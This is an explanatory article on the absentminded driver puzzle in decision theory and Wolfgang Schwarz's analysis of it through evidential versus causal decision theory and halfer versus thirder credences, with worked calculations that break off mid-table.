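# Wolfgang Schwarz's "Lost Memories and Useless Coins" and the absentminded driver

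## The driver's problem and the two disputes behind it

The absentminded driver is a puzzle in decision theory about a person who faces the same choice at two successive motorway exits and cannot tell them apart. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* as an example of what happens to rational planning when an agent loses information. The plan that is best before the trip seems to stop being best once the driver reaches an exit, although she has learned nothing unexpected and her preferences have not changed.

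Game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many solutions to the puzzle. In *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argued that the driver's right choice depends on two disputes that philosophers were already having about other cases. One is about how an agent should evaluate an act. The other is about self-locating belief, which is belief about where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like.

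### The plan made at the bar

A driver sits in a bar late at night and plans her way home. To get home, she must take the second exit off the motorway, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If she takes neither, she cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the motorway, with a payoff of 1. At an exit, she cannot tell which one it is or remember whether she has already passed one, and she knows this in advance. Piccione and Rubinstein also rule out notes or other devices for keeping count.

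If she can only decide between leaving and continuing, she cannot get home, because she would have to act differently at two places she cannot distinguish. Planning to leave would take her to the disastrous area and planning to continue would take her to the motel, so she plans to continue, with an expected payoff of 1.

A coin improves on this. Suppose she has coins of every bias, tosses one at each exit she comes to, and lets the result settle whether she drives on. Let *b* be the continuation probability, the chance that the toss sends her on. She then ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1 − *b*, at home with probability *b*(1 − *b*), and at the motel with probability *b*². Her expected payoff, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is

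U(*b*) = 0 · (1 − *b*) + 4 · *b*(1 − *b*) + 1 · *b*² = 4*b* − 3*b*².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*b*, which is zero at *b* = 2/3. This is the planning optimum, the continuation probability that is best when she chooses it before the trip and uses it at every exit. Its expected payoff is 4/3, compared with 5/4 for a fair coin. With this probability, she gets home on two trips in nine.

The driver gains only by tossing the coin afresh at each exit. A single toss at the bar to pick one of the two simple plans would give her an expected payoff of at most 1, which she can get without a coin. Following work by John Isbell in 1957, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that fresh tosses can beat every coinless plan only in problems with absentmindedness, where an agent may face two situations on one path that she cannot tell apart.

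### What changes at an exit

A driver without coins has planned to continue at both exits, and now she reaches one. Her plan takes her past both, so she considers it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving would bring 0 at the first and 4 at the second, an expected payoff of 2, while continuing brings her 1. She seems to have a good reason to abandon the plan she made an hour ago.

But if leaving is the right conclusion, she would have drawn it at the first exit too and never reached the second. So this must be the first exit, and there she ought to drive on.

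Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles. Under the first, a person who has chosen the best plan need not review it unless her information or tastes change. Reaching an exit therefore gives the driver no reason to review her plan, since she knew all along that she would reach one. The second principle requires her to maximise expected payoff at each moment, given what she then believes. The two principles never conflict for agents who forget nothing.

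Coins do not remove the conflict. Suppose she planned on 2/3. Over 300 such trips she would come to the first exit 300 times and to the second about 200 times, so on reaching an exit she gives credence 3/5 to its being the first. (Credence is degree of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1.) She now considers switching to some other *b* for the rest of the trip. If this is the first exit, the whole trip lies ahead and is worth 4*b* − 3*b*². If it is the second, she gets home with probability 1 − *b* and reaches the motel with probability *b*, which is worth 4 − 3*b*. Altogether she expects

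(3/5)(4*b* − 3*b*²) + (2/5)(4 − 3*b*).

This expression peaks at *b* = 1/3, with a value of 9/5. Keeping to 2/3 is worth only 8/5, so she wants to switch.

A second oddity is that, even if she sticks to her plan, she now values it at 8/5, though at the bar she valued it at 4/3. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein report Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern's point that she would accept 4/3 at the bar to call off the trip but would refuse the same offer at the first exit. Her valuation rises because she gets her credences by counting visits to exits, which gives extra weight to trips with two visits, and those are exactly the trips that avoid the disastrous area.

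Switching to 1/3 does not settle the matter either. A driver who expects to use 1/3 has credence 3/4 that she is at the first exit, and so prefers 1/2. In general, a driver who expected to continue with probability *p* now prefers 2/3 − *p*/2. Starting from 2/3, the revisions are 1/3, 1/2, 5/12, 11/24 and so on, converging to 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein give only the end point, which they describe as exiting with probability 5/9; the intermediate steps follow from their formula. At an exit, 4/9 is the only probability she would not want to revise. But she would not choose it at the bar, because the planning formula values a trip at 32/27, or about 1.19, with 4/9, against 1.33 for the planning optimum.

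Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argued in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox here, because a driver at one exit controls only what she does at that exit. The first of Schwarz's two disputes is close to the question of whether she may reason as though she controlled more.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Both sides of this dispute accept that an agent should weigh outcomes by their probabilities, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. In evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed, she judges an act by what she should expect given that she does it. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version of causal decision theory, she judges an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever it does not influence. The verdicts can differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

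The driver's act at an exit is a sign of this kind. The considerations that lead her to pick a coin at the first exit will be present again at the second, and she will have no memory that might lead her to choose differently. Her choice of coin now is therefore excellent evidence of which coin she uses at the other exit. It is much less clear that picking a coin now causes her to pick the same one there, and if she is already at the second exit, she has already made her choice at the first.

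In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) distinguishes the continuation probability the driver is evaluating, *b*, from the one she expects of herself at any exit, *c*. Her credence about which exit she has reached depends on *c*. If she is sure that she always leaves, she can be sure that this is the first exit. For an evidential decision theorist, *c* changes with *b*, because supposing that she picks 1/3 means supposing that she picks it at every exit where she chooses. The usual causal treatment holds *c* fixed while she compares values of *b*.

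The revision from 2/3 to 1/3 fits neither pattern. Piccione and Rubinstein let the new coin govern any later toss, as if *c* moved with *b*, yet they keep the credence of 3/5 derived from the old coin. In his draft, Schwarz treats this as an oversight and credits Aumann, Hart and Perry with spotting it. The combination is unstable, because a driver who takes her present choice as a guide to her next one has the same reason to take it as a guide to her last one. If she lets her credence move as well, and still counts visits, the best continuation probability is about 0.53.

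On the causal side, *c* raises a separate difficulty. It is the driver's forecast of the choice she is trying to make, so her ranking of the options can shift as she makes up her mind. *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, a blog post Schwarz wrote later in 2008, explains this with an old example. Death predicts people's movements very well, and tomorrow he will wait for you in the city where he expects you to be, Damascus or Aleppo. If you decide to stay in Damascus, that is evidence that he will be there, so Aleppo looks better, and if you decide to go to Aleppo, Damascus looks better. A decision problem like this is unstable, because settling on any option makes another look better. The coinless driver has the same trouble, since as soon as she resolves to leave, not leaving looks better.

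### Halfing and thirding

The second dispute is about the credence of 3/5, which came from counting visits to exits. There is a rival way to calculate the credence.

Philosophers usually argue about this through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which descends from another example in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper. On Sunday experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

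Halfers, among them David Lewis, answer 1/2 because Beauty already knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake up, so waking up gives her no information about how it landed. Thirders, among them Adam Elga, answer 1/3. Elga argued that if Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, and if she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. It follows that the three possible wakings (heads and Monday, tails and Monday, tails and Tuesday) deserve the same credence, and the coin lands heads in only one of them.

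Schwarz has traced the disagreement to whether rationality includes genuine rules about how beliefs at one time must fit beliefs at another. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, he recalls arguing in 2009 that halfing is the most plausible answer if there are such rules, and that without them one gets thirding.

The driver's case is Beauty's with a biased coin and a second toss. The toss at the first exit decides whether there will be another indistinguishable situation. A halfer keeps her credence in each outcome of that toss equal to its known chance, and then divides the credence for a trip among the exits it passes. So "leave" at the first exit gets 1 − *b*, and the *b* that belongs to "continue" she splits evenly between being at the first exit and being at the second. A thirder weights each possible exit by the chance that she reaches it, and rescales so that the weights sum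 to one. She is certain to reach the first exit, where her weight of 1 divides into 1 − *b* for "leave" and *b* for "continue", and she reaches the second with chance *b*. The weights add up to 1 + *b*. For a driver who expects to toss a coin with continuation probability *b* at any exit, the credences are these:

| Where she is and how the toss goes | Halfer | Thirder | Halfer at *b* = 2/3 | Thirder at *b* = 2/3 |
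|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exit, toss comes up "leave" | 1 − *b* | (1 − *b*)/(1 + *b*) | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| First exit, toss comes up "continue" | *b*/2 | *b*/(1 + *b*) | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| Second exit | *b*/2 | *b*/(1 + *b*) | 1/3 | 2/5 |

With a fair coin the halfer's column reads 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and the thirder's 1/3 throughout, as in Sleeping Beauty.

Piccione and Rubinstein described both rules years before the labels "thirder" and "halfer" existed. They called thirder beliefs "consistent" and halfer beliefs "Z-consistent", worked with the first, and said they had no firm view about which was right. They also thought the choice made no difference to the puzzle. It makes little difference on their formula. A halfer who planned to continue with probability 2/3 has credence 2/3, rather than the thirder's 3/5, that she is at the first exit. Her revised optimum is then 5/12, still well below the planned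 2/3.

But that formula uses only one of the halfer's probabilities. The table shows that she also disagrees with the thirder about the toss. Given that the driver is at the first exit, the thirder expects a 2/3 coin to come up "continue" with probability 2/3. The halfer expects this with probability 1/2, because she assigns 1/3 to being at the first exit with each result. Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation uses 2/3 for both of them.

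Halfers and thirders each depart from the known chances somewhere. In *Sleeping Beauty is testing a hypothesis*, Schwarz uses a fair coin and calls the two occasions Monday and Tuesday. The halfer's credence in tails is 1/2 for Monday's toss, as it should be, but 3/8 for today's. The thirder's credence in tails is 1/2 for today's toss but 2/3 for Monday's. Both consider tails less likely today than on Monday, so at most one of each side's two credences can equal the chance.

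### From one dispute to two

The 2008 draft, subtitled "no paradox for halfers", had a simpler message than the article. Schwarz announced it in his blog post *Sleeping Beauty meets the Absentminded Driver* as an argument that the paradox depends on the thirder's answer to Sleeping Beauty. If the driver reasons as a halfer throughout, including about the toss, and lets *c* move with *b*, her expected payoff at an exit is again 4*b* − 3*b*², and she has no reason to change her plan. The draft's discussion of causal decision theory was unfinished. Schwarz thought the theory ought to recommend the same thing but could not quite say why, and he left several notes to himself in the text.

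The later article seems to have come from that unresolved point. In the post about Death and Damascus, written some months after the draft, Schwarz no longer treats causal theory as bound to conform. He describes a halfer whose problem stays unstable even when she is allowed a coin. The new title was in use by June 2012, and the schedule of the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Munich, FEW (2012), lists "Lost memories and useless coins" as a talk, with Mike Titelbaum as commentator.

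In the published abstract, Schwarz describes the puzzle as an unstable decision problem combined with a version of Sleeping Beauty. Either halfing or thirding can be combined with either evidential or causal decision theory, and he holds that all four combinations "lead to interestingly different solutions". He draws lessons from these solutions about how to formulate causal decision theory, how to interpret strategies that involve chance, and how rational credence is connected with objective chance.

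## The evidential answers

To an evidential decision theorist, the coin the driver picks at one exit is evidence of which coin she picks at the other, so *b* applies at both. In the 2008 draft, Schwarz makes the match exact by assuming that she cannot pick her coin at random and that there is no risk of error in her reasoning. The assumed continuation probability *c* then always equals *b*, so one variable is enough.

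### Without a coin

An evidentialist driver without a coin should continue, as she planned, and she avoids the apparent circle in which settling on either choice makes the other look better. If she leaves whenever she reaches an exit, she leaves at the first one, so this must be the first and her payoff is 0. If she continues, she continues at both and gets 1. In the 2015 article, Schwarz reaches the same verdict for evidential theory. Halfers and thirders agree here, because a driver who leaves is certain to be at the first exit and a driver who continues ends up at the motel wherever she is now. Leaving seemed to be worth 2 only because the calculation mixed two suppositions. It took a credence of 1/2 in being at the second exit, which makes sense only for a driver who continues, and applied it to one who leaves.

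A critic may object that if the driver is at the second exit, leaving would take her home, and nothing she does now can change the fact that she passed the first. The evidentialist accepts both points but replies that leaving would be conclusive evidence that the driver is not at the second exit.

### Why a coin helps

To the evidentialist, continuing is worth 1 and leaving is worth 0. Tossing a fair coin to decide between two acts is normally worth the average of their values, which here would be 1/2, but at the bar it is worth 5/4, more than either act.

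The driver's choice of coin at one exit is evidence of her choice at the other, but the result of one toss is not evidence of the result of the other. If she decides to continue, she should expect to continue at both exits. If she decides to toss and continues because of the result, she should still expect an even chance of leaving next time. The same policy can therefore lead her to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, which she must do to get home.

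Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues give another example in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). To get the best payoff, 5, the player must go left at the first of two indistinguishable points and right at the second. If she repeats a single act, she gets at most 1, but tossing a fair coin between left and right can have an expected payoff of 5/4. An evidentialist who compared only the plain acts would miss the best plan, so she has to evaluate each coin as an option of its own.

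### The thirder's coin

Suppose the driver uses *b* at both exits. If she gets past the first, the rest of the trip is worth 4 − 3*b*, as before; if she does not, she gets 0. So to evaluate a coin she needs only her credence that she gets past the first exit on this trip.

For a thirder, this credence is 2*b*/(1 + *b*), the sum of her credences in being at the first exit with a toss that sends her on and in being at the second. The coin's value to her is

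[2*b*/(1 + *b*)] · (4 − 3*b*) = (8*b* − 6*b*²)/(1 + *b*).

The slope of this curve has the same sign as 8 − 12*b* − 6*b*², so it is zero at *b* = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, where the value is about 1.67. The draft traces the formula to an appendix in Rabinowicz's *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003). The 2015 article also reaches 0.53 for an evidential thirder.

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver kept revising her choice until she reached 4/9. The evidential thirder does not keep revising, because the coin she expected to use earlier does not appear in her formula. She chooses 0.53 at once and stays with it. However, this conflicts with the 2/3 she would have chosen at the bar.

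### The halfer's coin

A halfer's credence that she gets past the first exit is *b*, the known chance. The coin's value to her is therefore

*b* · (4 − 3*b*) = 4*b* − 3*b*²,

which is the planning formula. She picks 2/3 at an exit as she did at the bar, and expects 4/3 both times. The agreement covers every coin, so she would also give the same price for a poor coin in both places. It does not even matter how she divides her credence of *b* between the two exits, since both cases are worth 4 − 3*b*.

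In the draft, Schwarz reached this result by a longer calculation in which it is easy to make a mistake. The halfer's credence that she is at the first exit is 1 − *b*/2. Given that she is there, her credence that the toss sends her on is *b*/(2 − *b*), which is lower than the known chance *b*. Multiplying the two gives *b*/2, as it should. If she used the halfer's credence about the exit but mistakenly used *b* for the toss, her best coin would be about 0.58, and she would seem to have a reason to change her plan.

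The same pattern holds with other payoffs. In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz sets the payoff for home at 1 and the other two at 0, so the best plan is to toss a fair coin. For the halfer, the value of a coin with bias *b*, given that she tosses it, is *b* − *b*². This is highest for a fair coin, so her choice again matches the best plan. The evidential thirder would instead choose a bias of √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

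Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version for any decision problem with one agent. They use a form of halfing in which the agent keeps the planning probabilities of whole histories and rules out only those in which her present situation never arises. The driver meets an exit on every trip, so she rules out nothing. They show that an evidential halfer is content with her choice in a given kind of situation exactly when no other choice there would raise the planning value, holding fixed her choices in other kinds of situation.

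The best plan always passes this test, but other plans can pass it too. In the example with left and right, a later choice also affects the payoff, and one plan that passes is worth 1, while the best is worth 5/4. To improve on it, the player would have to change her choices in two kinds of situation together, but the test covers changes to only one at a time. The driver faces only one kind of situation, so this problem cannot arise for her.

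### Payoff per trip and payoff per exit

The gap between 2/3 and 0.53 comes from two ways of averaging. Suppose a driver makes 900 trips with a 2/3 coin, and the results match the chances exactly. She ends up in the disastrous area 300 times, at home 200 times and at the motel 400 times. Her total payoff is 800 + 400 = 1,200, or 4/3 per trip.

On those trips she meets 900 first exits and 600 second exits. If we record the trip's final payoff at each exit, we get 300 records of 0, 400 of 4 and 800 of 1. These total 2,400 over 1,500 exits, an average of 8/5. The total is double the 1,200 she earns because each trip that reaches the second exit has its payoff counted twice.

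Other coins compare as follows over 900 trips:

| Continuation probability | Total payoff | Exits met | Payoff per trip | Average over exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,125 | 1,350 | 1.250 | 1.667 |
| 0.53 | 1,148 | 1,375 | 1.275 | 1.670 |
| 2/3 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1.333 | 1.600 |
| 1 | 900 | 1,800 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidential thirder maximises the last column. A disastrous trip has one exit and every other trip has two, so a disaster has half the weight of any other outcome in her average. This makes her too willing to risk disaster for a better chance of getting home rather than to the motel, and she loses about 52 units of payoff over the 900 trips as a result. If she had to choose between a fair coin and a 2/3 coin at an exit, she would choose the fair one, although its payoff is lower.

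A change in valuation need not be a mistake, since the two averages measure different things. Rabinowicz accepts that the driver's evaluation of her strategy changes on the road, even though she expected the change of circumstances. But he holds that she only appears to be in danger of abandoning the strategy. For an evidential thirder the danger is real, because she uses the per-exit average to choose her coin.

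### Trading coins

In the 2008 draft, Schwarz used the thirder's valuations as an argument against thirding. With a fair coin, a trip is worth 5/4 to the driver at the bar and 5/3 at an exit. He suggested that if the coin's value changes in this way, someone could buy the coin from her before the trip and then sell it back at a sure profit.

How much she would pay for the coin depends on how much it adds to her expected payoff. Without it she would continue and get 1, so a fair coin adds 1/4 as judged at the bar and 2/3 as judged at an exit. Suppose it is her only coin and prices are in the same units as payoffs. A dealer buys it from her at the bar for 0.30 and offers it back on the road for 0.60. Both offers look good to her when he makes them, but together they cost her 0.30.

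Suppose the dealer waits only at the first exit. If the driver knows this, she no longer needs a coin, because she can continue when she sees him, leave when she does not, and be certain of getting home. If she does not know it, the dealer is profiting from information that she lacks.

In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) discusses a similar flaw in a bet against thirders that Christopher Hitchcock had described. On Sunday Beauty pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 on heads, and on Monday she pays 20 for one that returns 30 on tails, so she loses 5 however the coin lands. But the second bet is offered only on Monday. If Beauty knows that, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so her credence in tails returns to 1/2 and she declines. Conitzer adds that losing to a better-informed bookmaker is not a sign of irrationality.

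So the dealer must make his offer at both exits. He cannot sell the coin at the first, because if she found it in her pocket at the second, she would know where she was. He could rent it to her, charging a fee for each toss on a bill that she sees only at the end. She would pay once if she took the disastrous first exit and twice otherwise. An evidential thirder who rents the coin expects a payoff of 5/3 and, by the same credences, expects to pay 5/3 times the fee. Renting is therefore better than continuing without a coin as long as the fee is below 0.40.

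Suppose the fee is 0.35 per toss. The driver has sold her coin for 0.30 and pays either 0.35 or 0.70 for tosses she could have had for nothing. She is worse off however the coin lands, even though the dealer knows no more about the exits than she does. This is a Dutch strategy, a set of bets offered over time, each acceptable when offered, that together guarantee a loss. It works only if she doesn't expect the dealer to be on the road, since otherwise she would not sell the coin for so little. An evidential halfer avoids the guaranteed loss because she would not sell the coin for less than 1/4 or pay more than 1/6 per toss, so the dealer loses money whenever she leaves at the first exit.

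With that repair, Schwarz's suggestion holds against evidential thirders, but it does not show that thirding is wrong. Conitzer reports a proof by Rachael Briggs that, in Sleeping Beauty and variants of it, Dutch books fail against evidential halfers and causal thirders. An evidentialist counts a bet once for every waking, because she expects to make the same choice each time. A thirder gives extra credence to a possibility for every waking it contains. Either adjustment is enough on its own, and an agent who makes both adjustments counts the wakings twice. A thirder can therefore answer Schwarz by keeping her credences and giving up evidential decision theory.

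A bad result may also show little about credences. Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, argues that some unintuitive outcomes in such examples come from the difficulty of coordinating with one's past and future selves, at least under causal decision theory. Schwarz himself argued in a blog post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, that Beauty's vulnerability to Dutch books does not show that she is irrational, at least if she is a halfer. Anyone who excuses halfers in this way needs a further reason not to excuse thirders.

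Evidential halfers can also be led into a sure loss in some cases. In Conitzer's example, Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has forgotten Monday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or whichever of white and black was not used on Monday. On Sunday a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. If she takes every bet, she loses 2 however the coins land.

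In a white room, both halfers and thirders should have credence 2/3 that Tuesday's room is not grey. A causal theorist expects the second bet to return 22, which is less than it costs, so she declines. An evidentialist treats her acceptance in a white room as evidence that she also accepts in a black room. She therefore sees a 2/3 chance of gaining 18 across the two days and a 1/3 chance of losing 24. Her expected gain is 4, so she accepts.

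The evidentialist could avoid the problem by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one, but Conitzer finds this implausible unless the colour affects how she reasons. On Conitzer's account, halfing protects her only when she cannot tell apart the situations that call for the same reasoning. The driver's two exits meet that condition.

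## The causal answers and the use of a coin

Unlike an evidentialist, a causal decision theorist compares values of *b* while holding fixed *c*, the probability with which she expects to continue at any exit.

### Choosing at one exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry's solution in *The Absent-Minded Driver* works this way because they hold that the driver controls only the exit she is at. They add, in a passage that Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their reply, that she knows the same reasoning applies at both exits. So in a solution, *b* must be best with *c* held fixed, and *b* must equal *c*.

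Suppose she is a thirder who expects *c* of herself, so that her credences in the first and second exit are 1/(1 + *c*) and *c*/(1 + *c*). At the first exit, her present coin sends her on with probability *b*, and the rest of the trip is then worth 4 − 3*c*, because another toss will settle it. At the second exit, her present coin decides between home and the motel, which is worth 4 − 3*b*. Altogether she expects

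[*b*(4 − 3*c*) + *c*(4 − 3*b*)]/(1 + *c*) = (4*b* + 4*c* − 6*bc*)/(1 + *c*).

For any fixed *c*, this is a straight line in *b* with slope (4 − 6*c*)/(1 + *c*). She does best to continue for certain if she expects to continue with a probability below 2/3, and to leave if she expects one above 2/3. The line is flat only at *c* = 2/3, where every value of *b* is worth 8/5. The 2/3 coin is therefore her only ratifiable choice, meaning one that still looks best, or tied for best, once she expects to make it. It is also the coin she would have picked at the bar.

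Piccione and Rubinstein had described this approach in their original paper but did not accept that it was the only reasonable one. In their reply, they ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead the driver to think that changing her action now is no evidence about what she will do later. But a causal theorist can accept that it is evidence about her later actions and still deny that this evidence bears on her choice.

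Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a case in which the driver does control the next exit. A computer program picks her coin. She can type Y to accept its choice or N to switch to a new program, which uses a fixed continuation probability at this exit and any later one. Suppose the old program always picks 2/3, the new one would use 1/3, and she expects to type Y whenever she has the option. Then N is worth 9/5 to her and Y is worth 8/5, as in the original calculation.

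However, N is not ratifiable here either. If she expects to type N at the first opportunity, then having the option means that she is at the first exit. N is worth 1 there, while Y is worth 2 because it gives her the 2/3 coin now and lets her switch to the 1/3 coin at the second exit. So this is another unstable decision problem, and it does not show that causal theory favours 1/3.

The rise in the driver's valuation, from 4/3 at the bar to 8/5 at an exit, still needs explaining. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) explain this kind of change with a passenger who has no control over the car. The car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two exits that he cannot tell apart. Before the trip and again at each exit, he can pay $30 for a ticket that returns $100 if the car passes both. Before the trip his chance of winning is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average.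 At an exit his credence in winning is 1/3, so he expects to gain $3.33 and buys the ticket.

If the passenger buys at every exit but not before the trip, he gains $5 per trip on average. A ticket bought at the first exit is as bad as one bought before the trip, but a ticket bought at the second more than makes up for it. He can work this out in advance, so he plans to buy at the exits and does so. His valuation changes without any change of plan, and the same is true of a causal thirder who tosses the 2/3 coin.

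### Why the best plan is ratifiable

The agreement between the driver's plan at the bar and his choice at the exit does not depend on his payoffs. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that in any problem of this kind, a plan that is best in advance is also ratifiable for a causal thirder. Tewolde and colleagues prove a version of this result that shows why.

Suppose the driver slightly raises her continuation probability at both exits. The planning value changes by the effect of the increase at the first exit, plus its effect at the second multiplied by the chance of getting there. The additional effect of making both changes together is negligible for a small enough increase. When a causal thirder considers a change at one exit only, she adds up the same two effects, weighted by the same chances, and divides by the expected number of exits she reaches. Her slope is therefore (4 − 6*c*)/(1 + *c*),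 while the slope of the planning curve at *c* is 4 − 6*c*. So if no small change would improve the plan, no change at a single exit looks better to her.

The converse fails, because a plan can be poor even when no small change would improve it. In Tewolde and colleagues' example, where the player has to go left and then right, she also has a third act that gives her nothing. If she expects to choose that act every time, going left or right just once gains her nothing, so a causal thirder is content with a payoff of 0. An evidential halfer would switch to the fair coin between left and right. Tewolde and colleagues report that every choice an evidential halfer is content with also satisfies a causal thirder, but not the reverse. This problem doesn't arise for the driver, because she has only one ratifiable choice.

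The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision points fall into separate groups, and that she always knows which group she is in but cannot tell the points within it apart. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, the economist Oliver Board constructs a counterexample without this assumption. Where the assumption holds, the theorem can make a problem easier to analyze. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) applies a similar result to a negotiator who loses track of time. Her best commitment in advance, a fixed probability of accepting the other side's preferred offer, is also her best choice whenever she has to respond, so an analyst can find the equilibria without deciding what she should believe about the date.

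### Deciding without a coin

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) that a causal theory that looks for ratifiable choices works badly when the agent cannot randomise. Aumann, Hart and Perry did not find the case of a driver without a coin particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that the paradox is strongest in her case. They argued that rational choice is always choice from a given set of alternatives, and that it is not obvious that people have random devices available.

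In the 2015 article, Schwarz analyses this case with three states, which the driver cannot influence by what she does now. Her payoffs are these:

| State | Continue now | Leave now |
|---|---|---|
| First exit, and she would continue at the second | 1 | 0 |
| First exit, and she would leave at the second | 4 | 0 |
| Second exit | 1 | 4 |

None of the three states specifies what the driver does at the exit she has reached, so they avoid a difficulty that troubled Schwarz in the 2008 draft. In that draft, *c* covered every exit, including the present one. Her present choice clearly affects what she does at the present exit, so he doubted that she could hold *c* fixed.

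If she is sure that she leaves whenever she can, she is in the middle row and should continue. If she is sure that she continues, she is equally likely to be in the top row or the bottom one, and should leave. Continuing is better exactly when her credence that she will continue is below a cut-off, which Schwarz finds to be 2/3 or 4/5, depending on whether he assumes a uniformity condition.

Both figures are easy to reproduce. The figure of 2/3 follows if her acts at the two exits are independent, each with probability *x* of being "continue". A thirder then weights the three rows in the proportions *x*, 1 − *x* and *x*. The values of continuing and leaving are proportional to 4 − 2*x* and 4*x*, which are equal at *x* = 2/3.

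The 4/5 cut-off comes from assuming instead that she does the same thing at both exits. Let *x* be her credence, when at an exit, that she will continue. The rows now have credences *x*/2, 1 − *x* and *x*/2. Continuing is worth 4 − 3*x* and leaving is worth 2*x*, which are equal at *x* = 4/5. Halfers and thirders can both accept this calculation, since they would disagree only about how she arrives at *x*. At either cut-off, both acts are worth 8/5.

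Schwarz argues that the driver's deliberation may end with her credence at the cut-off. He draws on the philosopher Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which an agent keeps adjusting her expectations about her own choice. Suppose the cut-off is 4/5 and she starts with credence 1/2 that she will continue. Continuing looks worth 2.5 and leaving 1, so she becomes more confident that she will continue. If her credence overshoots to 0.9, continuing looks worth 1.3 and leaving 1.8, so it comes down again. If her adjustments get smaller, she settles at 4/5, where neither act looks better. She then has a stable opinion about what she will do but has not decided to do it.

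The same thing happens to the traveller who is trying to avoid Death. In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz imagines that you are this traveller and are 60% certain you will go to Aleppo. You should then think that Death is more likely to be waiting there, which is a reason to stay in Damascus. Your confidence in going falls to 50%, where the two cities look equally good. Schwarz says that every decision problem has an equilibrium like this. The equilibrium determines what you should believe about your choice, but not which city you should choose.

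In the Death case, the link between act and state depends on Death being a good predictor. The driver's problem needs no predictor. According to *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, the correlation between her two decisions comes only from her imperfect memory.

### What a coin adds for the thirder

If Death cannot predict a coin toss, the traveller can toss a fair coin and have an even chance of surviving. For Schwarz, the more important advantage is that deciding to toss does not undermine itself the way deciding on a city does.

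A coin also helps a causal thirder on the motorway. In the 2015 article, Schwarz extends the states to include which coin the driver would use at the second exit. Causal decision theory then leads her to the 2/3 coin, and she can decide to toss it and remain content with that decision.

But at the exit she has no positive reason to toss it. Her expected payoff is linear in *b*, so the value of tossing any coin is an average of the values of continuing and leaving, and cannot be higher than both. When she expects to continue with probability 2/3, tossing, continuing and leaving are all worth 8/5. If she broke the tie by always continuing, she would end up at the motel with a payoff of 1, rather than the 4/3 she could average with the coin. Yet as long as she still expected to continue with probability 2/3, she would not expect this to lower her payoff.

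In the 2008 draft, Schwarz made this into an objection to Aumann, Hart and Perry. Tossing the 2/3 coin is rational only if the driver is certain that she uses it at any exit. If she is certain of that, she should be indifferent between all her options and know that she would be equally indifferent at the other exit. It is then hard to see how she can be certain that she tosses the coin there.

The driver's memory of her plan supports her certainty only if she can count on herself to follow a plan when nothing at the exit favours it. This is so even if, as Aumann, Hart and Perry hold, she can coordinate her choices only at the planning stage. Whether she can count on herself depends on her character or habits, not on expected payoff at the exit. On this account, causal theory allows the best plan but gives the driver no reason to carry it out.

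The draft raises two further objections to the solution. First, the solution does not rank the other coins. They all tie at *c* = 2/3, although at the bar a fair coin is clearly worse than a 2/3 coin and better than continuing. Second, the solution gives no advice to a driver who lacks the right coin. Suppose she has only a fair coin and time for one toss. If she expects to toss it, she values tossing at 5/3 and continuing at 2, so she would rather continue. As before, if she expects to continue, she would rather leave, and if she expects to leave, she would rather continue, so she has no ratifiable option. With more time, she could continue with probability 2/3 by tossing the coin twice, leaving after two heads, starting again after two tails, and continuing otherwise.

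### Why a coin does not help the halfer

A causal halfer is worse off, because no coin of any bias gives her a stable choice. The draft's formula for her expected payoff combines the halfer's credences in being at the first exit and in the toss there sending her on, 1 − *c*/2 and *b*/(2 − *b*). It is equivalent to

(1 − *c*/2) · [*b*/(2 − *b*)] · (4 − 3*c*) + (*c*/2)(4 − 3*b*).

When *b* equals *c*, this is the planning formula again, but a causal theorist holds *c* fixed. For a driver who expects to toss a particular coin, the table compares leaving outright, tossing that coin, and continuing outright.

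| Coin she expects to toss (*c*) | Halfer: leave | Halfer: toss | Halfer: continue | Thirder: leave | Thirder: toss | Thirder: continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.13 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
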